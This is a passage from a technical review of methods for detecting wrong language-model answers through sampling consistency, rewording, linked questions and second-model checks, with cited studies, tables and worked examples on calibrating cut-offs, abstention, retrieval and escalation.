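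Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, offers the most direct evidence that later training weakens the signal. Liu drew ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, and for 40% of the questions all ten fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the share only to 38%. In a separate comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% before later training and 28.5% after.

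The effect varied widely between models. In a family based on Mistral-7B, the share of single-cluster questions rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example replies, and to 4.0% after training on preferences. But the share was only 0.5% for Tulu-3, a Llama-based model trained with both preferences and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow answers this much.

The exact shares are uncertain because Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs. A model that varied only its wording could therefore appear to vary its meaning. Grouping by sentence embeddings instead raised the 40% share to 79%, but embeddings can rate contradictory answers as similar. TruthfulQA's questions also tend to elicit popular misconceptions, so narrowing may matter less on other questions.

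*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning could produce repeated errors. Training can accidentally reinforce a wrong line of reasoning, which then takes probability away from better ones. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions were less varied on all six sets of maths problems. All three measures of variety fell, one of them from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K. These figures exclude wrong solutions, so they don't show whether the model's errors also became more repetitive.

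Other evidence suggests that later training can make the signal more useful. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, sampled final answers from different points in a model's reasoning. At each point, they estimated the entropy of the answers and the probability of the right one. They then calculated a correlation that is positive when the right answer becomes more likely as the entropy falls:

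| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before later training | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after later training | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before later training | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after later training | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

After further training, the Llama and Gemma models usually moved towards the right answer as they became more certain. The small DeepSeek reasoning model did the same on school maths, but on harder problems it tended to become more certain as the right answer became less likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that the link between certainty and accuracy weakens when problems are too hard for a model. The DeepSeek model is the only one of their 16 models that they list as trained with reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about the effect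 of reinforcement learning. The study also tracks certainty within a single line of reasoning, whereas a consistency test compares separate answers.

The Qwen reasoning model that Matta and colleagues tested is another counterexample, since agreement among its samples ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.825. Reinforcement learning can also affect a model's stated confidence differently from the agreement among its samples. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that after such training, models often refuse less and still express high confidence in wrong answers. But DeepSeek-R1, which was developed from DeepSeek-V3, had stated confidence that matched its accuracy better than V3's did on questions both models attempted.

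Later training makes some models' answers less varied, but this doesn't always make consistency tests useless. The best way to find out whether the tests are useful for a particular model is to take questions it gets wrong and count how often all its sampled answers agree.

### When samples differ but none is wrong

Disagreement can also be harmless, because some questions have several right answers. If a user asks for a drug that targets KRAS G12C, six of ten sampled answers might be sotorasib and four might be adagrasib, and both are correct. The semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. It would also be 0.67 nats if the user asked which KRAS mutation sotorasib targets and six answers were G12C, which is correct, and four were G12D, which is wrong.

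Other questions are ambiguous. "Who won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics?" could refer to the men's race, which Noah Lyles won, or the women's, which Julien Alfred won. A model that can answer both versions correctly may give either name.

Answers can also differ only in detail, like the dates in the Everest example. A better comparison tool can prevent this kind of false alarm, but it should not merge sotorasib with adagrasib, or Lyles with Alfred, because those answers have different meanings.

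Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two, so high semantic entropy can mean either that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that the question has more than one acceptable answer.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

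One way to separate them is to clarify the question and see whether the disagreement disappears. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, describe two earlier methods of this kind, by Hou and colleagues and by Walha and colleagues. A language model writes several clearer versions of the question, and the original model answers each one. In the method by Hou and colleagues, the total entropy splits into two parts:

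entropy of all the answers together = average entropy within each version + entropy due to differences between versions

In this invented example, the model gives ten answers to each of two versions of a question:

| Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total entropy | Within versions | Between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's race: 10 Lyles | Women's race: 10 Alfred | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
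| Men's race: 10 Lyles | Women's race: 6 Alfred, 4 Richardson | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sotorasib's target: 6 G12C, 4 G12D | The same question, reworded: 6 G12C, 4 G12D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the top row, all the disagreement comes from the ambiguous question. In the middle row, the model is also unsure who won the women's race (Sha'Carri Richardson came second). In the bottom row, the question was already clear, so rewording it makes no difference.

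Both earlier methods treat the disagreement that remains after clarification as ignorance. Vashurin and colleagues object that a perfectly clear question can still have several right answers. The request for a drug that targets KRAS G12C isn't ambiguous, but its 6–4 split would remain within each version and look like ignorance. They therefore divide uncertainty into three parts, using several candidate models instead of one:

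- specification uncertainty, the average difference between the answers to different versions of the question
- epistemic uncertainty, the average difference between the candidate models
- residual uncertainty, the variation that remains within each model's answers to each version

If specification uncertainty is high, it makes sense to ask the user what they meant. High epistemic uncertainty suggests that a better model could help. But if the models all have the same gap in their knowledge, their shared guessing would count as residual uncertainty. In the experiments by Vashurin and colleagues, residual uncertainty was the best of the three at detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question, so it can't be purely harmless variation.

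They also tested whether these scores could identify unclear questions. One dataset, CoQAR-U, pairs 1,000 clear questions with versions that lack necessary information. The other, AmbigQA, has 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. Each was tried with two sets of small Gemma models and one mixed set of models, which gave these ranges of AUROC:

| Score | Missing information (CoQAR-U) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) |
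|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy without clarification | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |

Specification uncertainty was clearly better on AmbigQA, but an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67 would still leave many ambiguous questions undetected. The method also depends on the language model that writes the clearer versions of each question. If that model leaves out the women's race, the score won't reflect the ambiguity.

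The result for ordinary semantic entropy on AmbigQA is surprising because it means ambiguous questions produced no more disagreement than clear ones. One possible reason is that models often interpret a question the same way in every sample. If all ten samples name Noah Lyles, the answer passes the consistency test, even if the user was asking about the women's race.

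## Rewording the question or asking another model

Repeated samples share a prompt and a model, so an error from either can appear in all of them. A program can make the test harder to pass by rewording the question, asking a related question whose answer must be consistent with the original answer, or asking a different model.

### Rewording the question

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, describe a model that answered "no" all three times it was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" The number is prime, but the answers agreed, so comparing them with each other did not reveal the error. When the question was reworded as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", the model answered "yes".

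Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original.
2. A separate prompt asks whether each new question really is equivalent, and the program discards any that are not.
3. The model under test answers the remaining questions.
4. The program compares each new question and answer, as a pair, with the original pair. The risk score is the share of pairs that differ in meaning.

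Step 4 has to include the questions because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. For example, answering "no" to "Does 3691 have any other factors?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?"

Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on the prime number questions, but that test makes the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves, and every number was prime, so a model that said "yes" to every reworded question would have got a perfect score. On two sets of 250 ordinary questions, where people had labelled the model's answers, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. Using more than five rewordings added little.

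Ganesh and colleagues use the term prompt multiplicity for answers that change with the form of the prompt while overall accuracy stays about the same. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. The table gives the range over the models for three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
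|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Order of six example questions shown first | 50 | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Wording | 10 | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT (medicine) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31–70% |

Accuracy figures don't show these changes. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right whatever the order of the options, but reordering the options changed its answer to 61% of the questions.

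To sort the errors, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt give the same answer. They count the answer as stable if that chance is at least 0.8. With ten versions, a 9–1 split scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and counts as stable, while an 8–2 split scores 0.68 and doesn't. Unstable answers count as randomness, even if the benchmark's standard prompt produces the right answer.

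Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were more often random, and many involved numbers.

The wording of TruthfulQA's questions stayed the same throughout, so some of the stable errors might disappear if the questions were actually reworded. The models are also small and old by current standards.

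Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested a larger model with more varied prompts. Members of a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On 28% of the questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right) for everyone who tried it. Only two or three people tried each question on average, so more rewording might have exposed some of these errors.

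Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. A model that tends to pick the letter C can repeat an answer for that reason alone. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) recommends rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation.

### When the new wording changes the meaning

A changed answer is evidence of an error only if the reworded question means the same as the original. "What is the target of Sotorasib?" might become "Which protein does sotorasib target?" or "Which cancer does sotorasib target?" A model could correctly answer "KRAS G12C", "KRAS" and "lung cancer", and the test would count these answers as disagreement.

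SAC3's equivalence check is meant to remove such questions, but it relies on a language model's judgement. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check their automatic paraphrases of Wiki-FACTOR, so some of the 37–48% may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. Shuffling options or examples avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

Rewording can also change what a search finds. When Ganesh and colleagues let the models use Wikipedia, different wordings often retrieved different documents. In one case, a model had consistently given 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. Some wordings retrieved a page with the correct year, 1989, and the model then answered correctly. In another case, the model had consistently been right, but some wordings retrieved irrelevant pages and its answers became inconsistent. If a system searches before it answers, rerunning the test with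 the retrieved documents held fixed can show whether the search or the model causes the disagreement.

### Asking linked questions

Linked questions have different answers that must be consistent with each other. The simplest pair asks whether a claim is true and whether its negation is true. A program sends each question to the model in a separate conversation, then checks whether the answers are consistent.

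In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test the consistency of predictions, which nobody can check against the outcome yet. In one example, a model gives a 50% chance that Donald Trump will be elected US president and a 70% chance that someone else will. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. If the model had to buy bets at its own odds, a trader could sell it a bet on each outcome, one for 50 cents and the other for 70, with each paying $1 if it won. Only one bet would pay out, so the trader would keep 20 cents whatever happened.

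Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They assume that the odds shift as the trader bets, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. If p is the probability of the event and q the probability of its opposite, the profit in dollars is

V = −2 ln { √[p(1 − q)] + √[(1 − p)q] }

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1, and 0.043 in the example. Probabilities of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%, give 0.01, the paper's threshold for a violation. The same 10-point excess raises the score more when one probability is near certainty, so 99% and 11% give 0.057.

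Other rules link more than two questions. If a party has a 50% chance of winning the Senate, and an 80% chance of winning the House if it wins the Senate, its chance of winning both must be 40%.

The researchers tested ten such rules on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score, so a high figure means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate:

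| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P × (Q if P) = P and Q together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities worked best, perhaps because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks but fails this one, because the rule requires the probability of both events happening to be 50% of 50%, or 25%.

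These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show how well a violation identifies a particular bad forecast. They also come from a small group of 2024 models, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to make them consistent with each other. The adjustments made its forecasts more consistent under the rules they targeted, but not reliably more accurate.

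For facts about order, a program can look for loops. If a model answers that Ann was born before Bob, Bob before Carl, and Carl before Ann, at least one answer is wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair in sets of dates and places, then estimated the share of comparisons that didn't fit one consistent order. On 20 items from ancient history, the estimated share was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 26% for the small Llama-3-8B. Comparing 20 items in both directions takes 380 questions, which is a lot for checking one answer.

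A model can pass all these checks with false answers that are consistent with each other. Lin and colleagues imagine a model whose answers place every country at the North Pole. A check can also fail because a question is badly written. For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" is not the negation of "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", because both would be false if the drug targeted something else.

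### Comparing with a second model

SAC3 also introduced a comparison between models, in which a second model answers the original question and its rewordings, and the program measures how often those replies conflict with the original answer. In the test of GPT-3.5, the comparison with Guanaco, a 33-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.88 on one of the two sets of ordinary questions, compared with 0.81 for rewording alone. It did worse than rewording alone on the other set, with 0.73 compared with 0.77.

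The second model also needs enough knowledge to answer. In a test about the colleges that US senators attended, Guanaco's replies exposed only 46% of the wrong answers, while rewording the question exposed 97%. Guanaco refused to answer many of the questions. A program should record these refusals separately, because they are neither agreement nor disagreement.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, consult the second model only when the first model's samples leave the result in doubt:

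1. Draw ten answers from the model under test and use an NLI model to measure their average disagreement.
2. Accept the answer if the disagreement is below a lower cut-off, and flag it if the disagreement is above an upper one.
3. In between, draw ten answers from the second model and measure the average disagreement between the two sets. Flag the original answer if this is above a third cut-off.

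The cut-offs come from a few hundred labelled questions. Averaged over the models under test, using Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 0.10 on two question sets and by 0.07 on another. A second model helped even when it was weaker than the one under test, though consulting it too often made the results worse.

The savings were modest. The program still had to query the second model on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain, and on 40% to 49% to keep 70% of it. The amount of added computation also depends on the models' sizes. If the second model is ten times as large as the first, querying it on 72% of questions adds about seven times the computation of the original test.

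Xue and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict wrong answers from the entailment scores between a model's own samples. The best existing formulas did almost as well. A better formula for the same scores would therefore add little, which is a reason to look beyond the first model.

However, the two-stage method has a serious weakness. When the first model repeats the same error, there is almost no disagreement between its answers, so step 2 accepts the error without consulting the second model.

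Checking every answer with less computation would avoid this. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the answer once without writing anything, and the program measures how low a probability that model assigns to the answer's words. On trivia, school maths and academic questions, this method beat scores based on the original model's uncertainty. It requires access to the second model's token probabilities.

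### How often models make the same mistake

A second model exposes an error only if it gives a different answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a benchmark with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another benchmark, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

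These figures are much higher than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' repeated errors, partly because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which one model repeated an error, including those the other got right. If a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors and disagrees with the first model on the other 70%. Multiple-choice tests also limit the number of possible wrong answers, and a shared preference for certain letters can increase the overlap.

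Asking more models doesn't always produce a more accurate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from a vote.

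Unanimity is a stricter test than a majority. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, so the mismatch reflected a shared convention about units more than a shared factual error.

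Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that share to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share from 9.8% to 6.3%, so choosing a more accurate second model can help more than choosing one from a different family.

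The measured results were similar. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families. Another way of reading the models' internal states reversed the order, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found only a small benefit from choosing models for their diversity. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for other groups that answered the same number of questions.

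Shared training data probably explains much of the overlap. Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, books and reference works, so the models can all learn a mistake that is common in those texts. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, possibly because these models have fewer random gaps in their knowledge and a larger share of their remaining errors comes from shared misleading text.

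Models with different names can also be more closely related than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also argues. In that project, a second model was tried only to save money, but it disagreed about one piece of translated code and revealed an error that earlier checks had missed. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, however, and a weak second model will disagree with many correct answers.

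### Errors that survive all three changes

Which change can expose a repeated error depends on why the model repeats it:

| Cause of the repeated error | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| A particular wording or order of options | Rewording the question or reordering the options |
| A habit of saying "yes" | Asking about the negation |
| A false belief that another model doesn't share | Asking that model |
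| A mistake that is common in the training data of both models | None of the three |

Gorbett and colleagues combined linked questions with a second model. They had 15 models judge pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". When two models both accepted a false claim, they sometimes both accepted its negation too, which exposed the error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes", this happened for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent. If both models do this, neither the negation nor the comparison reveals the error.

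The Rosa Parks answer could pass these checks in the same way. If two models have learned only the popular story, both will name Parks however the question is worded, and both will answer that no one refused to give up a seat before her. Adding more samples, rewordings or similar models would only make the wrong answer look more reliable, whereas checking it against a source that mentions Claudette Colvin would reveal the error.

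## Setting a threshold and acting on the result

To use a risk score, someone has to decide which scores are too high and what happens to those answers. Error rates vary too much between models and tasks for a published cut-off to be safe, so the cut-off should come from labelled answers from the system's actual use:

1. Draw a random sample of real questions, with the system's answers, and run the check on them.
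2. Have people label each answer right or wrong without seeing its score.
3. Estimate how much a missed error costs compared with a false alarm.
4. Choose the cut-off using part of the sample.
5. Measure the results on the rest, which played no part in the choice.
6. Repeat the process when the model, its settings or the questions change.

The sample has to include answers with low risk scores. If people label only the answers that the check flags, they will never see the errors it misses.

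### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose a reviewer corrects every flagged answer that is wrong. Reviewing an answer is then worthwhile if

probability that the answer is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error costs £50 and a review costs £5, reviewing any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong saves money on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when an automatic classifier should leave a case undecided.

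The right balance between catching faulty responses and avoiding false alarms depends on the use. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a source check that flags a response if it finds with high confidence that the source contradicts any claim. This check often catches 95% or more of faulty responses, but it also raises more false alarms. That suits an audit but could make a chatbot tiresome to use.

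Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, including 80 repeated errors. At one cut-off, a consistency test flags 85% of the other wrong answers, 5% of the repeated errors (because fresh samples occasionally differ) and 15% of the right answers. At a stricter cut-off, those rates rise to 95%, 10% and 30%.

| | All answers | Accepted at the first cut-off | Accepted at the stricter cut-off |
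|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 680 | 560 |
| Wrong, repeated errors | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong, other errors | 120 | 18 | 6 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **774** | **638** |
| **Share right** | **80%** | **88%** | **88%** |

The first cut-off raises accuracy among the accepted answers from 80% to 88%, but 76 of the 94 remaining errors are repeated. The stricter cut-off removes only four more of these repeated errors and rejects another 120 correct answers, so accuracy doesn't improve.

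If an error costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a review, accepting every answer is cheapest. Between 2.1 and 8.2 times, the first cut-off is cheapest. Above that, reviewing all 1,000 answers is cheapest, because even the accepted ones are wrong 12% of the time. The stricter cut-off is never the cheapest choice here.

### How many labelled answers are enough

To measure a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes roughly

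n = 4p(1 − p) / m²

cases. Measuring an 85% catch rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 wrong answers. If one answer in five is wrong, that means labelling about 1,000 answers. A margin of 10 points takes about 50 wrong answers, or 250 in total. The false-alarm rate needs less work, because right answers are more common.

Sometimes the aim is instead to show that no more than, say, 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calculate an upper limit on the error rate at each candidate cut-off, then choose the loosest cut-off whose limit is below the target. They compare two limits. Hoeffding's is simple to calculate. If a share r of n accepted answers is wrong, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low, it is

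r + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

The Clopper–Pearson limit uses exact binomial probabilities and needs far fewer labels than Hoeffding's limit when errors are rare. With δ at 5% and no errors among the accepted answers, a 5% target needs 59 labels, compared with 600 under Hoeffding's limit, and a 1% target needs 299. If 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, the 5% target needs about 400 labels.

Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The strict remedy is to fix the candidates in advance and divide δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the number of error-free answers required rises from 59 to 104.

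Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy from ten samples. These are the Clopper–Pearson results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, averaged over random splits of the data:

| Model | Wrong without a check | Accepted with a 5% target | Accepted with a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 66% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 39% | 61% |
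| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 4% | 13% |

For Vicuna-13B, the method found a cut-off for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those splits the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%. When a target is barely achievable, a cut-off tends to pass only if the calibration answers happen to be unusually good.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately answers are labeled right or wrong. On trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was high enough, but an answer can pass that test and still contradict the reference. More than 5% of answers could therefore be false even when errors, as defined by this test, are limited to 5%.

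### When no cut-off meets the target

More labels don't help if too many wrong answers have the lowest possible risk score. In the invented example, even a test that caught all 120 other errors would leave 76 repeated errors among 756 accepted answers, an error rate of 10%.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a floor in real models. When they used entropy-based scores to decide which biomedical questions Ministral-8B should answer, they couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% without refusing nearly all the questions. Cut-offs tuned to stricter targets missed those targets by a wide margin.

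They then added a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether its answer would be right. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, the classifier often gave wrong ones a higher risk score. Combining the two signals generally brought error rates closer to the targets across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but adding the classifier to semantic entropy didn't reliably help on the hardest medical questions.

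### When to calibrate again

A cut-off can stop working when the model's settings change, even if users ask the same kinds of question. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models at different temperatures and levels of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing either setting could shift the scores enough to make a calibrated system much less reliable than its original test suggested.

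Wording matters too. Matta and colleagues found that the agreement among a model's samples changed by 16 percentage points on average when they reworded a question. A company whose customers phrase questions differently from its test set may therefore need another cut-off. (Godbole and Jia found a similar problem with source checks, where corrections calibrated on one system often failed on others.)

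It makes sense to rerun a fixed set of labelled questions after every change and have people label any new answers. A random sample of accepted answers is also worth labelling regularly, though a small sample can reveal only large changes in the error rate. If 12 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

### Abstaining

The simplest response to a high risk score is to withhold the answer. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of doing so on trivia questions. One method abstained when a model's sampled answers disagreed. Another, VeriFY, trained the model to ask itself a related question, answer the original again, and abstain if its two answers conflicted. The table gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The VeriFY results are for the version that leaves only the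 false statements out of the training signal.

| Model | No check: right / wrong | Abstain on disagreement: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 50.0 / 13.7 |

For Gemma, abstaining on disagreement removed about half the wrong answers and few right ones. For the small Qwen model, it removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also almost three quarters of the right ones. VeriFY kept more right answers in every case, but it left Llama with almost five times as many wrong answers as abstaining on disagreement did. The developer of a quiz app might prefer VeriFY's balance, while a pharmacy might prefer to abstain on disagreement.

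### Retrieving evidence

When an answer is uncertain, a system can also look for evidence and answer again. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) studied when this is worthwhile in *Know Before You Fetch*. They used the probability a model assigned to its own answer instead of disagreement between samples, but the decision about whether to look for evidence is the same.

When the budget allowed an average of only half a passage per question, choosing the questions by low confidence beat the best policy that ignored confidence in all seven tests, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a larger budget, the benefit depended mainly on the quality of the search. The table gives results for trivia questions with five passages each:

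| Model and search | Right without passages | Right with five | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passages supplied with each question | 54% | 84% | 34% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, search of Wikipedia | 54% | 56% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, search of Wikipedia | 68% | 62% | 9% | 16% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. With good passages, retrieving two or three for every question worked at least as well as using confidence to choose how many. With the Wikipedia search, skipping retrieval for confident answers prevented some of the damage retrieval caused and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 5.1 points over the best simple policy.

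Computing the confidence score took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so the method saved time only if it skipped retrieval for most questions. A score based on five or ten samples would usually take even more computation. If a good search is available, it therefore makes sense to retrieve for every question and use the uncertainty score only to decide which answers need more scrutiny.

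A consistency score can still be unreliable after the model retrieves new evidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved text conflicts with the answer. A source check tests for that conflict directly.

### Passing the question to a stronger model

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* tested whether disagreement among sampled answers could identify the questions a small model should hand to a larger one. The Cisco researchers gave 250 school maths problems to two Gemma-3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy from ten samples identified the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87.

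The small model alone got 37% of the problems right, and the large model alone got 48%. These scores are low for such problems, perhaps because a limit on answer length cut off some of the working. Passing the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 53%, compared with 44% when the same number were chosen at random. The combination beat the large model alone because the small model sometimes answered correctly where the large one failed. In about 4% of the problems passed on, the large model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

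However, the ten samples cost more than they saved. If a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model one, and the program draws k samples and passes on a share r of the questions, the system is cheaper than always using the large model only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples per question and 56% of questions passed on to the large model, the system would break even only if the large model cost 23 times as much to run as the small one. The researchers estimated the ratio at 12 from the models' sizes, so the system cost 39% more than using the large model every time. With five samples, the signal was about as accurate as with ten, and some settings were slightly cheaper than the large model at equal or better accuracy.

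The study also found that semantic entropy had a high AUROC, 0.83 to 0.87, on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule that counted the digits and operations in each problem did equally well. Anyone testing a consistency score for this purpose should compare it with a simple estimate of how hard the question looks.

How well consistency reveals wrong answers also depends on the task. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Its answers were consistent even when they were wrong, so the program couldn't tell which ones to pass to the stronger model. The gain in accuracy also depended on the choice of stronger model. Pairing a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model with Phi-3.5-mini raised accuracy by 26 points on average, but pairing it with a larger SmolLM2 raised it by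 only 3. These figures are rough because each test used only 20 to 50 questions and Mudgal set each cut-off with 15 examples.

### Sending the answer to a person

Staff time usually limits how many answers people can review, so it matters how many of the errors are among the answers they check. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured this on questions that require calculations from company filings, where about 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong. If reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, choosing them at random would expose 20% of the errors, choosing them by asking the model whether each answer was true would expose 37%, and choosing them with a classifier that reads the model's internal state would expose 45%.

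Even with the classifier, 1,000 answers would contain about 300 errors, and the reviewers would see 135 of them. About one in five of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

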